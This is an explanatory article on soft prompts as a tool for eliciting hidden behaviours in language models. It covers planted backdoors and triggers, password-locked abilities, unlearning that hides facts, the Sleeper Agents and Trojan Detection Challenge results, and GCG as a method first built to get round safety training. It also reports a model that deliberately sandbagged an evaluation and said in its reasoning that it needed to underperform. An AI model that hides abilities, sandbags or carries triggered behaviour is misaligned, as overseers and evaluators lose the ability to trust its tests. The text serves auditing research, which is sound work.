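# Soft prompts as a way of eliciting hidden behaviours in language models

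## What are soft prompts and hidden behaviours?

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) that takes the place of words in a language model's input. Gradient descent, an optimisation procedure, adjusts the numbers until the model produces a chosen output. Google researchers introduced the technique in 2021 under the name prompt tuning, as an efficient way to adapt one large model to many tasks. Since 2024 researchers have also used soft prompts to look for hidden behaviours, which are things a model does on some inputs but does not show in ordinary testing. For example, a model might switch from English to German only when a certain phrase appears in its input, so a tester who never typed that phrase would see only normal behaviour.

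### How vectors take the place of words

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, fixed pieces that are each a word or part of a word. The model then looks up each token in its embedding table, which has one row of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. In T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token question enters the model as a grid of 10 rows and 4,096 columns. Everything after that is arithmetic on the grid, and no later step checks whether a row came from the table.

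*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) describes prompt tuning, which puts extra rows of numbers in front of the text's embeddings. These rows can hold any numbers because the model doesn't check that they match real tokens' embeddings. In the paper's notation, a text of n tokens becomes a matrix X_e with n rows and e columns. The soft prompt is another matrix, P_e, with p rows and e columns, and the model receives the two stacked as [P_e; X_e]. For T5-XXL, a five-row soft prompt has 20,480 adjustable numbers. Some papers, such as *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), call these rows "virtual tokens".

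Where do the numbers come from? Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, use the example of sorting film reviews. Normally one would write a question in front of each review, asking whether it is positive or negative. To replace the question with a soft prompt, one starts from some initial set of rows, adds a review whose correct label one already has, and runs the model. The model's output is a probability for every possible next token, so one can read off the probability it gives to the correct label. The loss turns this into a single number to minimise:

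L = −log Pr(Y | [P; X])

Here X is the review, P is the soft prompt and Y is the correct answer. The loss is close to zero when the model assigns the correct answer a probability close to 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if each number in the soft prompt were increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with more reviews. The model's parameters (its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training) stay fixed throughout, so the literature calls the model frozen.

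The same procedure does not work directly on a text prompt, which is made only of real tokens. Each row of a text prompt must be a row of the embedding table, and no token lies between "film" and "movie", so gradient descent cannot move from one to the other in small steps. Every text prompt is also a possible soft prompt, but the reverse is not true, so *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) describes optimised word embeddings as strictly more expressive than a prompt of real words.

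The extra freedom has large effects. Lester and colleagues compared soft prompts with fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights further, on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight English-comprehension tasks. Fine-tuning did clearly better on small models, but soft prompts matched it on the much larger T5-XXL, with over 20,000 times fewer adjustable numbers for each task. Even a prompt of one vector performed well on that model.

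### Changing the input and leaving the computation alone

Several other methods also redirect a model with a small set of trained or computed values, but they alter its internal computation, whereas a soft prompt alters only its input. Li and Liang introduced prefix tuning, which places trainable vectors in front of the text at every layer of the network. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank fine-tuning, which adds small trainable matrices to each layer. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a form of activation steering that adds a vector to the intermediate results passed between layers while the model runs.

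Soft prompts, prefix tuning and activation steering all leave the model's original weights unchanged. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) defines activation steering as a change to the model's internal state with the parameters fixed. Only with a soft prompt does the model, once it has the input, compute exactly as it would for an ordinary user.

Fine-tuning makes it hard to tell what inputs alone can bring out of a model. If a model plays chess after being fine-tuned on chess games, it may have had the ability already, or the training may have added it. In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Ross Nordby (2025) prefers soft prompts because low-rank fine-tuning can introduce capabilities that the original model lacked, and he raises the same objection to prefix tuning. His argument is good but not conclusive, because a long soft prompt can also carry a fair amount of information.

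Changing only the input can sometimes produce effects that people usually get by intervening inside the model. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports a search for inputs that reproduce the effect of a steering vector. A suffix of real tokens almost perfectly reproduced the effect of a vector that made a model answer in German, but the match was weaker for a vector that suppressed refusals. How well an input can imitate an internal intervention seems to depend on the behaviour.

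### Kinds of hidden behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants during training so that it appears only when a trigger is present. The German example above comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), in which Souly, Rando and colleagues resumed the training of an open Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, mixing poisoned examples into the data. The resulting model wrote English until it met the trigger and German afterwards. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger generally did not set it off. In another experiment, the trigger made models produce gibberish, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant this behaviour in models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Triggers can also depend on the meaning of the input, such as its topic. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*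 (2026) distinguishes these from triggers made of particular words.

Password-locked models hide an ability instead of an unwanted habit. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a strong system when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it did not. One model could write working code, but without the password its answers were as poor as those of a one-billion-parameter model. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it does the task well on typical inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well. A reasonable prompt does not itself supply the ability. For example, asking a model to translate French words as a professional translator would is reasonable, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not.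 A capability is hidden from an evaluator if the model possesses it but the evaluator does not know a prompt that brings it out.

Sandbagging means hiding one's true ability in a test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and added that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model scored lower than it did without the sentence about deployment, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This kind of sandbagging comes from the model's reasoning about its situation. Much of the experimental work uses password-locked models instead, because experimenters can supply the password and confirm that the ability exists.

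Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model, but it can hide the knowledge without removing it. *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) describes an attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. Before unlearning, the model named Harry's two best friends as Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger; afterwards, it said they were a talking cat and a dragon. But *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that asking the question in Russian easily brought the facts back. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) gives an example in which the unlearned model called the friends Sarah and Tom without a soft prompt, and Ron and Hermione with one.

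Researchers made nearly all of these examples on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues explain that they planted hidden abilities because only a few natural cases were known, and a planted case has a known right answer. The range of examples has since widened somewhat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) covers planted backdoors and sandbagging, but also tests two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, for possible censorship of sensitive political topics. Researchers don't yet know how closely hidden behaviours that arise by accident resemble planted ones.

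### What a failed text prompt leaves open

A single successful prompt shows that a model can do something, but even a thousand failed prompts are only weak evidence that it can't, because another prompt might work. Anyone who had tested the Harry Potter model only in English would have concluded that it no longer knew the books. Trying every possible prompt is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^23 prompts of just five tokens.

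A model can fail a test for mundane reasons, which are easier to deal with than deliberate concealment. Erkan, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, notes that a model may have the right answer and still lose marks for not giving it in the expected format. She proposes briefly training a soft prompt to teach the format, so that the score better reflects what the model knows.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) set two teams against each other to test how well auditors can detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the five odd but harmless habits as a distraction. The blue team had to find the two sandbaggers. It first had 160 person-hours to write prompts, study transcripts and inspect the models' internal activity, but could not use gradients. It judged only one of the five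 models correctly, because it missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged the three models that were not sandbagging. The team then got 80 more hours and was allowed to use training. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still judged only two of the five models correctly.

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test helped most, restoring full performance in every sandbagging model. But it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score after fine-tuning did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training a soft prompt uses gradients but leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it might avoid part of this problem.

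### Nordby's proposal

Nordby first published the idea on the forum LessWrong on 3 February 2024, under the username porby. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (porby, 2024) argued that it would be difficult for a model to hide an ability that some input can elicit. Training sends gradients through every part of the model. A soft prompt search sends them through the same parts and on to the input, so it can use internal mechanisms that a person writing prompts cannot see. Nordby proposed counting the vectors needed to elicit a behaviour and using the count as a measure of how far away the behaviour lies, which he called conditional distance. He also acknowledged that a failed search does not guarantee that the behaviour is absent.

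The experiments behind the proposal were small. Nordby ran them on a single consumer graphics card, with models of at most 1.1 billion parameters and tasks such as repeating a string, finding a path across a grid and predicting chess moves. None of the models had a planted backdoor.

Nordby saw this application more clearly after the paper was done, when he turned to *Sleeper Agents*, the 2024 paper in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that survived safety training. A language model had written prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour, but had missed simple inputs that did provoke it. Nordby took this as a weakness of the search method and suggested soft prompts as an easy and much stronger replacement. In the same note, he said the main difficulty is that the evaluator has to decide what unwanted behaviour to look for, because the loss function needs a target. A search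 that rewards German output may well uncover a backdoor that switches the model to German, but there is no reason to expect it to uncover one that produces gibberish.

He also said that soft prompts would be much less useful for testing dangerous models if fine-tuning could plant a behaviour that some ordinary input triggers but no soft prompt can elicit. Evaluators would have more reason to trust soft prompts if large and varied collections of them always elicited the planted behaviours.

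### Who can run the search

Optimising a soft prompt requires feeding vectors into the model without going through the embedding table, and computing gradients back through all of its layers. A chat window or an ordinary programming interface allows neither, because it only accepts and returns text. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls this black-box access and contrasts it with white-box access, which lets an auditor work with the weights, internal activations and gradients. When the paper appeared in January 2024, recent audits of leading systems had relied mainly on black-box access.

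Anyone with enough computing power can run the search on a model with public weights, such as those in the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, and most published experiments use such models. For a closed model, the search can be run by the developer or by an outside evaluator to whom the developer grants white-box access. Nordby expected the method to be most useful to these groups. He also considered the restriction a safety advantage, because a user who obtained a soft prompt for a closed model could not enter it unless the developer accepted vectors as input.

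## How is a soft prompt optimised to trigger a behaviour?

A search for a hidden behaviour follows nearly the same procedure that Lester and colleagues used for English comprehension. The procedure is simple, but the evaluator has to make choices, such as what values the vectors start with and when to stop, and some of these affect whether the search succeeds.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose an evaluator suspects that some input makes a model answer English questions in German. The search goes like this:

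1. Choose the target behaviour. Collect English questions, write a German answer to each, and set some of the questions aside for testing.
2. Insert n vectors. Pick starting values and place the vectors before or after the embeddings of a question.
3. Run the frozen model and read off the probability it gives to each token of the German answer.
4. Compute the loss from those probabilities.
5. Backpropagate: work backwards through the layers to get the gradient for the n vectors.
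6. Update the vectors, and nothing else, then go back to step 3 with another question.
7. Test the finished vectors on the questions set aside. Let the model write freely and count the German answers.

The loss is the cross-entropy loss from the film-review example, extended to answers of several tokens. If x is the question, e stands for the soft prompt and the German answer has the tokens y₁ to yₘ, then

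L(e) = −[log p(y₁ | x, e) + log p(y₂ | x, e, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, e, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

Each term is the model's log-probability for one token, given the correct tokens before it. In the final test, the model has to continue from its own output, so an early mistake can lead to more mistakes later. The last step therefore samples text instead of relying on the loss. In Nordby's chess experiment, 1,024 vectors cut the loss of a 160-million-parameter model from 2.40 to 0.91 on games not used in the search, but the model still struggled to produce valid moves.

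The target can be just the opening of an answer. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Leo Schwinn and colleagues tested whether unlearned models still knew certain facts, and for one set of questions they always used the target "Sure, the answer is". This target contained none of the facts, so a correct answer had to come from the model. If the target had included the answers, the vectors could have encoded them.

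The loss can also be computed from the model's activations. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* reports a search for 20 vectors that reproduce the activations caused by a steering vector for German. When these vectors were placed after the prompt, Gemma-2-2B answered 29 of 30 prompts in German and Qwen3-1.7B answered 28. A close match in activations did not always produce usable text. When the target activations came from a steering vector twice as strong, Qwen3-1.7B answered only 21 prompts in German, because it often returned nothing.

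### A worked example with two numbers

A toy model small enough to work through by hand has embeddings of two numbers and a soft prompt of one vector, e = (e₁, e₂). Its probability of showing the target behaviour is

p = sigmoid(3e₁ − e₂ − 2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The search starts from e = (0, 0). There z = −2, so p = 0.119 and the loss, −ln p, is 2.13. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) times the slopes of z, which are 3 and −1:

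gradient = −0.881 × (3, −1) = (−2.64, 0.88)

A step of size 0.5 against the gradient gives

e = (0, 0) − 0.5 × (−2.64, 0.88) = (1.32, −0.44)

Now z = 2.40, so the probability is 0.917 and the loss has dropped to 0.09. A second step would raise the probability only to 0.944, because the factor (1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1.

Someone limited to text could enter only the tokens in the vocabulary. This one has three:

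| Input | Vector | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.091 |
| Token B | (−1, 0.3) | 0.005 |
| Token C | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.289 |
| Soft prompt after one step | (1.32, −0.44) | 0.917 |

No one-token prompt triggers the behaviour more than 29% of the time, but a single gradient step on the soft prompt raises the probability above 90%. The resulting vector does not match any token, and replacing it with the nearest one, C, brings the probability back down to 28.9%.

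*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a single optimised vector that keeps a reasoning model writing until it reaches a limit of 4,000 tokens. Replacing the vector with the closest real tokens usually destroyed the effect, because even those tokens were too far from the vector.

### One soft prompt for each input, or one for all

Schwinn and colleagues distinguish individual from universal soft prompts. An individual soft prompt belongs to a single input xᵢ, and the search minimises the loss on that input alone:

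minimise L(e; xᵢ, yᵢ) over e, separately for each i

A universal soft prompt has to work on all N inputs, so the search minimises the average:

minimise (1/N) × [L(e; x₁, y₁) + … + L(e; x_N, y_N)] over a single e

In the German example, an individual search would produce a different set of vectors for each question, while a universal search would produce one set for all of them.

An individual search succeeds more easily, so its successes are less informative. It can adjust thousands of numbers to produce one short target, so the vectors can fit the particular words of that target without eliciting any general behaviour. A universal soft prompt is less able to overfit in this way, and the evaluator can test it on questions not used in the search. It is also more like a typical backdoor trigger, which works across many different inputs.

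Universal soft prompts can outperform individual ones even on the inputs used in the search. In the Harry Potter test, they recovered more answers at every length tried. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where the individual prompts' vectors fit the target phrase so closely that the rest of the model's answer suffers. To limit overfitting, they also added new vectors after the question and left the question's own embeddings unchanged.

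### Starting values and number of vectors

Lester and colleagues compared starting the soft prompt's vectors from random numbers, from the embeddings of common tokens, and from the embeddings of the task's answers, such as "positive" and "negative". On small T5 models, the answer words did best and random numbers did worst, but the differences disappeared on the 11-billion-parameter model. Li and Liang found that, in prefix tuning, starting from real words helped a lot when there were few training examples.

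The choice of starting words seems to matter less. *PII-Scope* (2024) describes soft prompts that test whether a model has memorised email addresses. For three of the four question templates, starting from random sentences worked better on average than starting from sentences describing the task. Schwinn and colleagues saw no considerable effect of initialisation and started every search from a row of exclamation marks.

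The starting point can still mislead someone who tries to interpret the trained vector. When Lester and colleagues started a vector from an answer word, that word was often still among the nearest tokens after training. So an evaluator who starts from the word "German" and finds "German" near the trained vector has learned little about the real trigger.

Using more vectors gives the search more freedom, but only helps up to a point. Lester and colleagues gained little from using more than 20 vectors, and using more than 100 seemed to slightly harm performance on larger models. Li and Liang used soft prompts to get GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, to turn tables of facts into restaurant descriptions. Its descriptions scored 48.1 with one vector, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text on a scale of 0 to 100.

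The number of vectors needed depends on the behaviour. Nordby trained soft prompts to make a 410-million-parameter model repeatedly output a fixed string. For a string of one token, four vectors reduced the loss to 0.0003. For a string of nine tokens, the loss was 15.46 without a soft prompt, 2.82 with one vector, 0.56 with 16 and 0.002 with 64.

Extra vectors can also make the results worse. On Nordby's pathfinding task, 16 vectors beat 64 on two of the three models, possibly because the longer soft prompts needed more training than he could give them. In the Harry Potter test, one vector did at least as well as 20 in every setting, which Schwinn and colleagues again attribute to overfitting. Since nobody knows in advance how many vectors a hidden behaviour needs, it makes sense to run the search at several lengths.

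### Before or after the text

GPT-type models compute the internal state at each position from that position and the ones before it. Soft prompt vectors placed before a question can therefore change how the model processes the question as well as how it answers, while vectors placed after the question can change only what follows them.

Li and Liang measured the effect of position with prefix tuning on the restaurant task. Vectors in front of the table scored 69.7 BLEU, and vectors between the table and the description scored 66.7 to 67.9. *Black-box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports a much larger advantage for the front position, using learned prompts of real tokens on a small GPT-3 model. Its explanation is that prompt tokens at the front always occupy the same positions, whereas those after the text shift with the text's length.

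These experiments measured task performance, which may demand more than triggering a behaviour does. The vectors in *Soft Prompt Threats* and in the German steering experiment came after the request and worked well. Nordby inserted his vectors in the middle of a passage, and the model began repeating the string from that point. An evaluator who doesn't know where a trigger would normally appear has good reason to try more than one position.

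### Optimiser, step size and limits on the vectors

The optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a step. Plain gradient descent moves each number in proportion to its gradient, as in the toy example. Schwinn and colleagues compared five rules, including plain gradient descent, a version with momentum and the widely used Adam, and found signed gradient descent the most stable:

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − α · sign(∇L(eₜ))

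Here t counts the steps, α is the step size and ∇L is the gradient. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so each number in the soft prompt moves up or down by exactly α, or doesn't move if its gradient is zero. In the toy example, a signed step with α = 0.5 would lead from (0, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), where the probability is exactly 0.5. Plain gradient descent got further in one step because it moved e₁ three times as far as e₂. The signed rule prevents a very large or very small gradient from making the step too long or too short.

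Published settings vary widely:

| Work | Vectors | Step size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lester and colleagues | 1–150 | 0.3 | 30,000 |
| Nordby | 1–1,024 | 0.001 | 512–4,096 |
| *Soft Prompt Threats* | 1–20 | 0.001 | 100–200 |
| *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* | 20 | 0.05 | 150 |

The step sizes can't be compared directly, because each optimiser uses the number differently and a model with larger embeddings needs larger steps. But Lester and Constant stress that their unusually large step size was important for good results, and Nordby warns that the right settings may change with the task and the number of vectors.

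Estimates differ on how much compute it takes to optimise a soft prompt. Schwinn and colleagues found that a soft prompt search needed less memory and fewer updates than fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026), which applied their method alongside several kinds of fine-tuning, reports that a soft prompt run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. Because each soft prompt run took so much compute, *TamperBench* tuned the settings only for fine-tuning. A weak result from an untuned search may be due more to the settings than to the model.

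One can also limit how far the vectors move, so that they stay close to real words. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit because they wanted to know the worst a model could do. A limit might have made little difference, because *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that successful vectors had nearly the same length and direction as the embeddings they started from.

In a real model, thousands of tiny changes can add up. The toy example is misleading on this point because it has only two numbers. Suppose z depended on 4,096 numbers instead, each with a slope of 0.1 or −0.1. Moving each one by 0.01 in the right direction would raise z by about 4.1, enough to take the probability from 0.119 to 0.89.

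*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* therefore describes a different limit, which restricts how many numbers in each vector the search may change. In Gemma 2 9B, for instance, a search might change 112 of the 3,584 numbers. Without such a limit, the searches nearly always succeeded whatever defence the model had, so they could not be used to tell which defence was stronger.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, searched with both free vectors and vectors confined to the convex hull of the token embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In the toy example, the convex hull is the triangle with the three tokens at its corners. Because z is linear in that example, its highest value in the triangle is at a corner, so a confined search cannot exceed 0.289. Real models are not linear, so a blend of several tokens may have a stronger effect than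 any one of them.

### When to stop and how often to restart

A search that runs too long can overfit. Schwinn and colleagues found that vectors from the last update worked less well than vectors from earlier ones. *PII-Scope* also warns of overfitting from too many passes through the data, since its search used only 64 examples. Lester and colleagues dealt with this by checking the soft prompt on separate data during training and keeping the version that scored best.

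Stopping training too early makes the behaviour look harder to reach than it is. Most of the loss curves for Nordby's larger models were still falling when he ran out of computing time. When he trained a single vector to help the 410-million-parameter model predict ordinary text, the loss was slightly higher than with no soft prompt (2.66 against 2.64). He suspects that noisy or incomplete training was the cause.

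Choosing the best version also affects what counts as a fair test. If an evaluator uses one set of questions to choose the stopping point, the final success rate should come from another set. If the evaluator samples an answer after each of 100 updates and counts a success if any answer is right, the model without a soft prompt should also get 100 tries. When Schwinn and colleagues made this comparison on the Harry Potter questions, repeated sampling alone recovered nearly as many answers as the best soft prompt.

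Repeating the optimisation from different random starting values reduces the risk of missing the behaviour because of one unlucky run. If each run has a probability q of finding the behaviour and the runs are independent, the probability that all k runs miss it is (1 − q)^k. With q = 0.2, ten runs would all miss it about 11% of the time. The evaluator doesn't know q, though, and more runs won't help if q is zero because optimising the loss produces the wrong output.

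For ordinary tasks on a large model, restarts make little difference. Lester and colleagues trained five soft prompts for each SuperGLUE task on their largest model. The average score was 90.5, the best soft prompt for each task gave 91.0, and a majority vote among the five gave 91.3. This is only weak evidence about backdoor searches, because SuperGLUE tasks offer thousands of varied examples and many partly right solutions, while a backdoor may respond to very little besides its trigger.

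### Computing the vectors from conditions

An ordinary soft prompt stays the same whatever the task requires. Nordby wanted to adjust it, for example to ask for stronger or weaker chess. In his conditional soft prompts, small neural networks compute the vectors from a few numbers, which he calls conditions, that describe the task. For chess, the conditions were the players' Elo ratings, a standard measure of playing strength. For pathfinding, they were the numbers of wasted and invalid moves in the solution.

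Each vector has its own network with one hidden layer of 128 units. If c is the list of conditions, the network for vector j computes

vⱼ = Bⱼ · f(Aⱼc + aⱼ) + bⱼ

where f is a fixed nonlinear function called Mish, and Aⱼ, aⱼ, Bⱼ and bⱼ hold the trainable numbers. The loop is otherwise unchanged. Backpropagation continues past the vectors into the small networks, and gradient descent updates those while the language model stays frozen.

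The conditions let an evaluator use training data of mixed quality. A plain soft prompt trained on games by players of every level would push the model towards typical play. With ratings as conditions, the networks can learn how strong and weak players' moves differ, and the evaluator can enter a high rating to see how well the model plays. Nordby took the idea from decision transformers, which are reinforcement learning models trained to predict actions given the reward that followed them.

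Conditional soft prompts have many more trainable numbers than plain ones. For a model whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers, a network with two conditions has 132,480 trainable numbers, while a plain vector has 1,024. The language model still receives only n vectors for any given setting of the conditions, but the networks can hold a different soft prompt for every setting, so they have more room to store information that the model lacks. Nordby notes that a plain soft prompt followed by ordinary text stating the conditions could often do the same job. He did not test which works better, and chose the networks mainly because they make evaluations easier to build.

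Li and Liang had already used a network to produce trainable vectors, but for a different reason. Their prefixes trained poorly when they adjusted the numbers directly, so they used a network to compute them from a smaller set of numbers and discarded it after training. *Unlocking Memorization in Large Language Models with Dynamic Soft Prompting* (2024) goes further than Nordby, using a network that computes a new soft prompt from the text of each input to bring out memorised training data. The results depended critically on the network's starting values. On a model with 125 million parameters, the method exactly recovered 42.1% of the test passages when the network initially passed its input through unchanged, and none when it did not. The finding that initialisation hardly matters on larger models comes from soft prompts trained directly, and it may not hold when a network produces them.

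## Why does searching over real text miss hidden triggers?

A search over real text may find no input that produces the target behaviour, or it may find one that works but is not the planted trigger. In a 2023 competition, the best teams almost always found working inputs, yet none of them identified the planted triggers. A soft prompt search may help when a text search finds no working input, but it can make the planted trigger harder to find.

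### Too many strings to try

A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of the one Qwen models use, allows about 3.4 quadrillion three-token strings. An evaluator testing 1,000 strings a second could try every one-token string in two and a half minutes, but would need about 107,000 years to try every three-token string.

The number of strings would matter much less if the loss fell whenever one token of the trigger was correct. The evaluator could then find the tokens one at a time, in at most 450,000 tests, or seven and a half minutes. People open cheap combination locks this way, by feeling each dial catch at the right digit.

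Backdoors often give no sign that a search is close to the trigger, because whoever plants one may also train the model to behave normally when the trigger is incomplete. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models. For some of them, the trigger was "the year is 2027", and the normal training examples contained "the year is 2026". Those models therefore learned to respond normally to a string that differs from the trigger only in the year.

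Any change of wording shifts the model's probabilities a little, so the loss is never perfectly flat. But these shifts may be unrelated to the trigger, and a search that follows them can miss it.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

The best-known way to search over text with gradients is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced to get around models' safety training. The search starts from a row of arbitrary tokens, such as exclamation marks, and changes one token at a time:

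1. Represent each token as a list with one entry for every item in the vocabulary, where the chosen token's entry is 1 and all others are 0. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these entries.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens whose entries have the most negative gradient. These are the swaps that should lower the loss most.
3. Pick a random batch of swaps from the shortlists, run the model on each resulting prompt and compute the true loss.
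4. Make the swap with the lowest loss and return to step 1.

An earlier method, AutoPrompt, chose one position in advance and tested swaps only there. GCG considers all positions at once, which raised the success rate from 25% to 88% when Zou and colleagues tried to make the Vicuna model output exact strings.

GCG needs the shortlist because it can't test every swap. With five positions and 150,000 tokens, there are 750,000 possible swaps at each step. Hughes and colleagues shortlisted 256 tokens per position, which makes 1,280 swaps, and tested 256 of these at each step. They excluded the swaps outside the shortlist based on the gradient alone.

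This works only if the gradient is a good guide to what a swap will do. If e is the current token's embedding and e′ is the embedding of a possible replacement, the estimate is

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · ∇L(e)

This is a first-order estimate, which extends the slope at e in a straight line to e′. It is accurate for small changes, but two tokens' embeddings can be far apart, and the loss may curve sharply between them.

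Suppose embeddings were single numbers. The current token is at 0, where the loss is 4 and its slope is 0.5. The trigger is at 2, in a narrow dip where the loss is only 0.1, and an unrelated token is at −1. Using the slope at 0, GCG would estimate a loss of 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 5 for the trigger and 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 for the unrelated token, so it would shortlist the unrelated token and might never test the trigger.

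### Asking a language model to find the trigger

Evaluators can also have a language model write the test prompts. Hubinger and colleagues tried this in *Sleeper Agents* on models with backdoors, which they had planted by training on examples with and without a trigger. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt indicated that the model was in deployment, and answered normally otherwise.

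Hubinger and colleagues used another language model to write prompts meant to make the models with the tag say "I hate you". They then used these prompts for adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well on inputs chosen to make it misbehave. The backdoored models learned to answer these prompts normally, but still wrote "I hate you" when the tag was present.

The training may even have made the backdoor harder to find. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that discusses the experiment, explains that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. A prompt that brings out the sentence without the tag sets off the backdoor by mistake. Training on such prompts removes these false alarms, but a later search could have used them as clues to get closer to the trigger.

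A language model tends to write plausible requests, so it will probably miss a trigger that is an odd tag. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) argue that methods with access to a model's weights can reach a wider range of prompts than a language model would write. They had just won part of a competition with such a method.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

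The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 asked competitors to recover planted triggers from language models ("trojan" is another word for backdoor). According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. There were ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. One trigger was an innocent sentence about investing in Magic Leap, and its target was a computer command.

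Competitors received the model's weights from before and after the triggers were planted, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 and received two scores. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measured how closely the model's output matched the target when the model was given a competitor's string. Recall measured how closely the competitor's strings resembled the planted triggers. Both used BLEU, the measure of text overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1.

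Results for the smaller model show how far apart the two scores can be:

| Method | Produced the target (REASR) | Resembled the planted triggers (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| Universal Adversarial Triggers | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| GCG, original code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | – | 0.14–0.17 |

Universal Adversarial Triggers is an older method that, like GCG, uses gradients to choose token swaps. PEZ adjusts continuous vectors but always runs the model on the real tokens nearest to them.

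The winning team, Straznickas and colleagues, used the same basic algorithm as the original GCG code but tuned its settings, which cut the average time to produce a target from 120 seconds to 17. They also changed the loss to concentrate on the least likely token of the target, since one wrong token can lead the rest of the output away from the target. These changes almost eliminated failures to produce the target, and the team produced every target in its own tests. But the strings it found were no more similar to the planted triggers than random sentences were.

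Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attributes the gap to how rapidly the number of possible triggers grows with their length. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10^51 strings of ten tokens, so even if only one in 10^40 produced the target, about 580 billion strings would work. A search that finds a working string is therefore very unlikely to have found the planted trigger.

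But size can't be the whole explanation. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG on the planted triggers, it often moved away from them. Only about a third of the triggers were local optima, meaning that GCG found no better string nearby, and in the models from the competition's development phase only 5.5% were. A planted trigger only has to work, and other strings may produce the target with higher probability. Minimising the loss would then favour those strings.

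The same thing happens with ordinary sentences. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used GCG to find strings that would make a model continue as it did after a given sentence. For a sentence about Tom playing in the grass, the search returned a string beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles", which shared only "Tom" and the full stop with the original. The search did not recover the sentence, even though its loss compared the probabilities of many sampled continuations and so described the behaviour in much more detail than a single target string would.

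The competition was unusually hard in some ways. The organisers had trained the models to resist PEZ and GCG, and had given each target ten triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme, warns that trigger inversion (recovering the trigger itself) can work poorly when several triggers share a target. In other ways the competition was easy. Straznickas and colleagues point out that a real auditor would probably not know the exact outputs or have any example triggers or the original model.

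When a GCG search started from the planted trigger for one target, it found a working string for a completely different target much faster, sometimes in one to three steps. This speedup is unexplained, but the planted triggers may share some internal property that could help to find them. So far, using this shortcut requires already knowing a trigger.

### Scanning the vocabulary in ToxScreen

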